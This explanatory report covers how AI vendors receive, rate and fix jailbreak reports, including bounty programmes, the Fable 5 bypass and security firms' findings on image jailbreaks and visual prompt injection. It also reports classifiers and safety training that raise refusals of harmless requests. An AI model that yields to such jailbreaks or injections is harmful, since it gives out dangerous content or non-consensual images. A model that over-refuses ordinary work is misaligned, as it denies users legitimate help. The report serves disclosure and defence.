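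OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, but their main programmes exclude most jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay separately for jailbreaks that get a model to answer a range of questions about biological threats. Vendors have also fixed weaknesses that no bounty covered, though outsiders can seldom confirm that a fix works.

### From report to remedy: Fable 5

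Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one of the best-documented recent cases, which involved software vulnerabilities rather than images. After the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of the researchers' report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

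To judge the severity, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

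The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, as The Decoder mentions in its report on the model's return. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities, so the user may still get the answer. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the information was low-risk, but it means the 99% figure applies only to Fable 5's answers, not to what a user of the product can obtain.

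### Reproducing a failure that happens only sometimes

Google's 2024 review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explains why even a well-written report with a screen recording may not be enough for staff to confirm a failure. Closely related models respond differently to the same input, and a failure can disappear and return as the company adjusts a model. Staff who can't reproduce the failure don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens about once in a hundred tries.

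A vendor that tests a reported attack only a few times can miss a real weakness if the attack relies on repetition. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, 20 tries will all fail 82% of the time, and 100 tries will all fail 37% of the time. It takes 299 tries to bring that down to 5%. When Hughes and colleagues resent recordings that had already succeeded, they got harmful answers only 15% of the time, so a vendor that tried such a recording five times would get no harmful answer in about 44% of cases.

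OpenAI limits the reports it has to handle by setting a reproducibility threshold. Its public safety bounty, which opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts a third-party prompt injection only if it can be reproduced at least half the time. An injection that works on one try in five would not qualify, but if fifteen assistants each read the page containing it, the chance that it hijacked at least one would be about 96%.

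Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the programme's first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Google says this is similar to the rate across its wider bounty programme. The figures mainly cover security and abuse problems, so they don't show how Google handles jailbreaks.

### Rating severity

Anthropic argues that governments and AI companies need a common scale for jailbreaks, since neither had an agreed standard for when to act on the Fable 5 report. It proposes four criteria:

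- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and how many retries an attack needs
- how easily someone can find the technique

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since published a similar draft framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft scores each of the four criteria from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical. The gain over existing tools counts most and limits how much the other three scores can change the rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

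Kumari points out in *Explained* that the framework concerns cybersecurity safeguards. Its main criterion, gain, would work poorly for image generators. A jailbreak that produces a nude picture of a real person would probably score 0 for gain because other tools can already make such pictures, even though the person in the picture is harmed just as much. The Forum stresses that a score of 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless.

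Microsoft rates the severity of security weaknesses but not of harmful content. It rates a prompt injection critical if an attacker can take another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the victim doing anything, and important if the victim has to click. The same scale applies to inputs altered to mislead a model, including images with altered pixels, so an altered photograph that made an assistant leak someone's email could be rated critical. For harmful content, Microsoft only decides whether a report is in scope for investigation, so an altered photograph that helped its own user obtain forbidden instructions would get no severity rating.

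### What the bounty programmes pay for

The table summarises how the four companies treat jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across a wide range of requests rather than just one.

| Company | Jailbreaks in the main bounty programmes | Closest findings it pays for | Where other jailbreak reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions | Third-party prompt injections; universal biology jailbreaks, through a private programme | Occasional private campaigns on particular harms |
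| Anthropic | Excluded from the security programme | Universal biology jailbreaks, through a separate programme | An email address for model safety |
| Google | Excluded | Attacks that change a victim's data or leak it | Feedback buttons inside its products |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Content problems usually unpaid | Prompt injections that affect other users | Its security reporting portal |

OpenAI does not pay for jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that anyone can find with a search engine. It may pay for other findings if they could directly lead to users being harmed and the company can take a specific step to fix them. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in its private biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge.

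Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to the company's set of harmful biology questions, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Accepted testers get free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers, so they attack roughly what customers use. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks.

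These programmes would reward few of the image attacks described so far. A picture that got a model to answer a whole set of biology questions might qualify. A disguised request about fraud or violence, or a prompt that made a generator draw a nude figure, would generally earn nothing unless OpenAI made an exception.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google offers up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in its main products. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and so are prompt injections on their own, although an injection that caused a data leak would seem to qualify because of the leak. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google asking people to keep reporting jailbreaks through the feedback function in its products.

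Google gave three reasons in 2024 for leaving jailbreaks out of its bug bounty program. They usually affect only the user's own session, so their impact is hard to assess. Staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which makes it difficult to reward only the first person to report one. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, and blocking them all may be impossible.

Duplicates are a real problem, but the argument about the user's own session doesn't hold for image generators, because the victim of a sexual deepfake is usually someone other than the user. Google said it would give some researchers grants to study jailbreaks and would keep reviewing the exclusion, but the newer programme still has it.

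When one company's product uses another company's model, a weakness can also fall outside both companies' bounty programmes. In its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, whose public programme excludes most jailbreaks. Researchers can still report harmful Copilot content to Microsoft, but they usually aren't paid for it.

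In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that even well-connected testers have little influence. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He writes that these developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set the timetable for fixes themselves and don't guarantee that they will act. He considers OpenAI and Anthropic the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak. He apparently doesn't count feedback buttons, presumably because researchers who use them have no reason to expect a reply.

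### Legal protection and secrecy

Testing a commercial model for harmful answers can break its terms of use, so researchers want a promise that the vendor won't sue them. In its security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, though it alone decides what counts as good faith. It also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days.

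The same policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme, and the vendor asks researchers to report them by email instead. The policy is unclear on whether the legal promise covers those emails. It also rules out tools that generate substantial traffic, which could exclude much automated red-teaming. A system such as JPRO, which uses up to 35 turns for each of 2,000 requests, can send up to 70,000 messages in one test.

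The terms of Microsoft's Copilot bounty include a legal safe harbour. Google's prohibited-use policy has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, which Google says allows security researchers to report problems through the product. OpenAI does not promise legal protection in its safety bounty announcement.

A vendor can promise not to take action against researchers itself, but it can't make illegal material legal. Microsoft's security team doesn't accept reports containing child sexual abuse material and directs people to other reporting channels. Outside researchers therefore can't safely test whether image generators will produce this material, one of the most serious risks of these systems, by trying to generate it.

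Vendors that pay for jailbreaks often require testers to keep them confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic require testers in their biology programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, testers need the company's permission to publish even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Secrecy makes sense for a technique that might help someone build a biological weapon, particularly if the technique also works on a competitor's model, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the fix.

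Google gives researchers more freedom to disclose the flaws its programme covers, under the motto "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks them for time to fix a flaw before they publish but doesn't try to control what they disclose afterwards.

### Three reports from security companies

Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses, because they sell protection against them. Their findings may still be correct, but vendors' replies and independent tests are especially useful for checking them.

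In 2025 Enkrypt AI published a report on Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B, two models from the French company Mistral. According to Tech Monitor, Enkrypt AI claimed that the models were 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to child sexual exploitation and, when attacked, 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tech Monitor's article contains no reply from Mistral.

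A ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A model that fails 60 times as often as another could fail 6% or 90% of the time, depending on whether the other model fails 0.1% or 1.5% of the time. Enkrypt AI attributes the failures to prompt injections hidden in image files, though an attack is a jailbreak if users supply the image themselves.

The blank-image test by Zhang and colleagues gives the report some independent support. Pixtral-12B was easy to attack in that test, and became much easier to attack with an image attached. This fits the claim that the model was poorly protected, particularly when it received images, but can't confirm the factor of 60. Because Pixtral-12B is an open model, Mistral can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

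Mindgard's *Bypassing Image Safeguards in ChatGPT* (February 2026) describes how the company got ChatGPT to produce nude images, including some of well-known people. Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the behaviour and that such images should no longer be possible. It also thanked the researchers in a statement for publication.

OpenAI called the problem a bug, which suggests it found a specific fault in the system around the model. It didn't say publicly what it changed, and Mindgard doesn't report testing the system after the fix. The announcement is therefore good evidence that OpenAI acted, but weaker evidence that the fix blocked every variation of the technique. The fix also doesn't protect other vendors' products, as Mindgard's later jailbreak of Grok illustrates.

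Davison (2026) reports in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* that the security company DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic that instructions hidden in images could redirect several of their models, but includes no reply from either vendor.

OpenAI answered Mindgard but did not respond when journalists asked about White Circle's results. Mindgard reported a specific failure, and a vendor can more easily announce a fix for that than for the new failures White Circle's system keeps finding.

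### What the remedies cost

Safety training with images changes the model itself, so the protection remains when someone runs the model without filters. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, this training made multimodal attacks much less successful but nearly tripled refusals of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. A newly trained model can also be weaker against some attacks than its predecessor, as GPT-5.2 was against Mousetrap.

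A quicker response is to scan images for harmful writing, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V. The scanner has to process every image, though the great majority are harmless. The FigStep study also found that such a scanner can read the words correctly and still fail to recognize that they are harmful.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduces Anthropic's classifiers, which check both the request and the answer. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution, uses a language model to generate example conversations from it, and trains the classifiers on those conversations. The output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

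In an automated test with synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

Red-teamers also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so this result doesn't prove that the more permissive version, which was cheaper to run, was equally strong. Participants in a later public challenge found a universal jailbreak.

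*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that checks requests in two stages. A cheap classifier examines everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a more thorough one. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit, the thorough one costs 100, and 2% of conversations need both. The average cost is then

1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units

compared with 100 for a thorough check of every conversation. Anthropic reports a fortyfold saving over its baseline classifier, which also judged requests and answers together, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. The saving comes with a risk, because the thorough classifier never sees an attack that the cheap one misses.

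Anthropic's attack figures come from tests that used text, so they don't show how many image-based attacks its classifiers would stop. A text classifier can't judge a generated image, but it can catch a harmful written answer to a request sent as an image, as Azulay and colleagues found with a small open classifier and a visual cipher.

Vendors can make a classifier stricter by setting it to block even requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says Fable 5 had a much larger one than any of its earlier models. Suppose a classifier blocks every request with a danger score above 7, and a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score from 8 to 5. The request gets through. With a threshold of 4, the classifier would still block it, but would also block an innocent debugging question that scores 5. Anthropic sends requests blocked on Fable 5 to a weaker model, which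 makes such mistakes less annoying.

Suspending accounts works against people who try repeatedly. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated detection with human review and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. Suspensions could limit attacks that need hundreds of attempts, such as Best-of-N, but they can't recall an answer or picture the user has already saved. Suspended users may also find ways back in, and OpenAI's safety bounty pays for reports of ways to evade its bans.

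### Image input in system cards

System cards provide little detail on whether a vendor's safeguards work as well on images as on text. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives no failure rate for OpenAI's checks on uploaded pictures. OpenAI counts image-based requests in a category called "Other", together with religious figures, jailbreak attempts and compromising pictures of real people. Violating images got through for 1.64% of the prompts in that category on Sunburst, 1.53% on Flare and 2.08% on Images 2.0. The rate for uploaded pictures alone could be much higher or lower.

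OpenAI also tested its monitor for biological content on a set of images. It reports that the monitor finds violations and avoids false alarms about as well as its text systems do, but gives no figures for either.

OpenAI's comparison of the old and new systems on the same prompts is good practice. A vendor could document a fix for a reported jailbreak in the same way, adding harmless requests to measure wrongful refusals.

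Google DeepMind published Gemini 3 Pro's image safety score only as a change from the previous model's, so customers can't work out from that figure how often Gemini 3 Pro fails on harmful images.

### Whether an outsider can check a fix

To check whether a vendor has fixed a weakness, an outside tester needs the original technique and enough attempts. If an attack used to work 10% of the time, the tester needs 29 failures in a row before the chance of seeing that result without a fix drops below 5%. For an attack that worked 1% of the time, the tester needs 299. That many attempts at a forbidden request could get the tester's account suspended, and the vendor may change the safeguards again during the test.

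Even a clean result applies only to the prompts the tester used. Anthropic's 99%, for example, refers only to the technique that Amazon reported. Finding out whether the underlying weakness remains requires a new round of red-teaming to look for variations.

Independent comparisons can test safeguards more broadly. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test that used combinations of more than 60 published jailbreak techniques against four commercial models. For each model, FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random and 500 with expert guidance. It counted an attack as universal if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

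| Model | From random search | From expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The search found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which shows that vendors can block known attacks that still work easily on competitors' models. Either model may still have universal jailbreaks, because the search used only documented techniques. The test covered weapons and cyberattacks, so it can't confirm OpenAI's repair of the nudity safeguards.

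Governments can get access that outsiders lack. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to give US officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share new safeguards built after significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

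The article sets no separate requirement for images, sound or video. It focuses on large-scale harm, so a provider could concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks and do less testing of things like altered photographs or handwriting in a minor language. Providers must give their documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish the full test results. The office may therefore be able to check whether a vendor has fixed a reported weakness, but the researcher who found it has to rely on the vendor's word.
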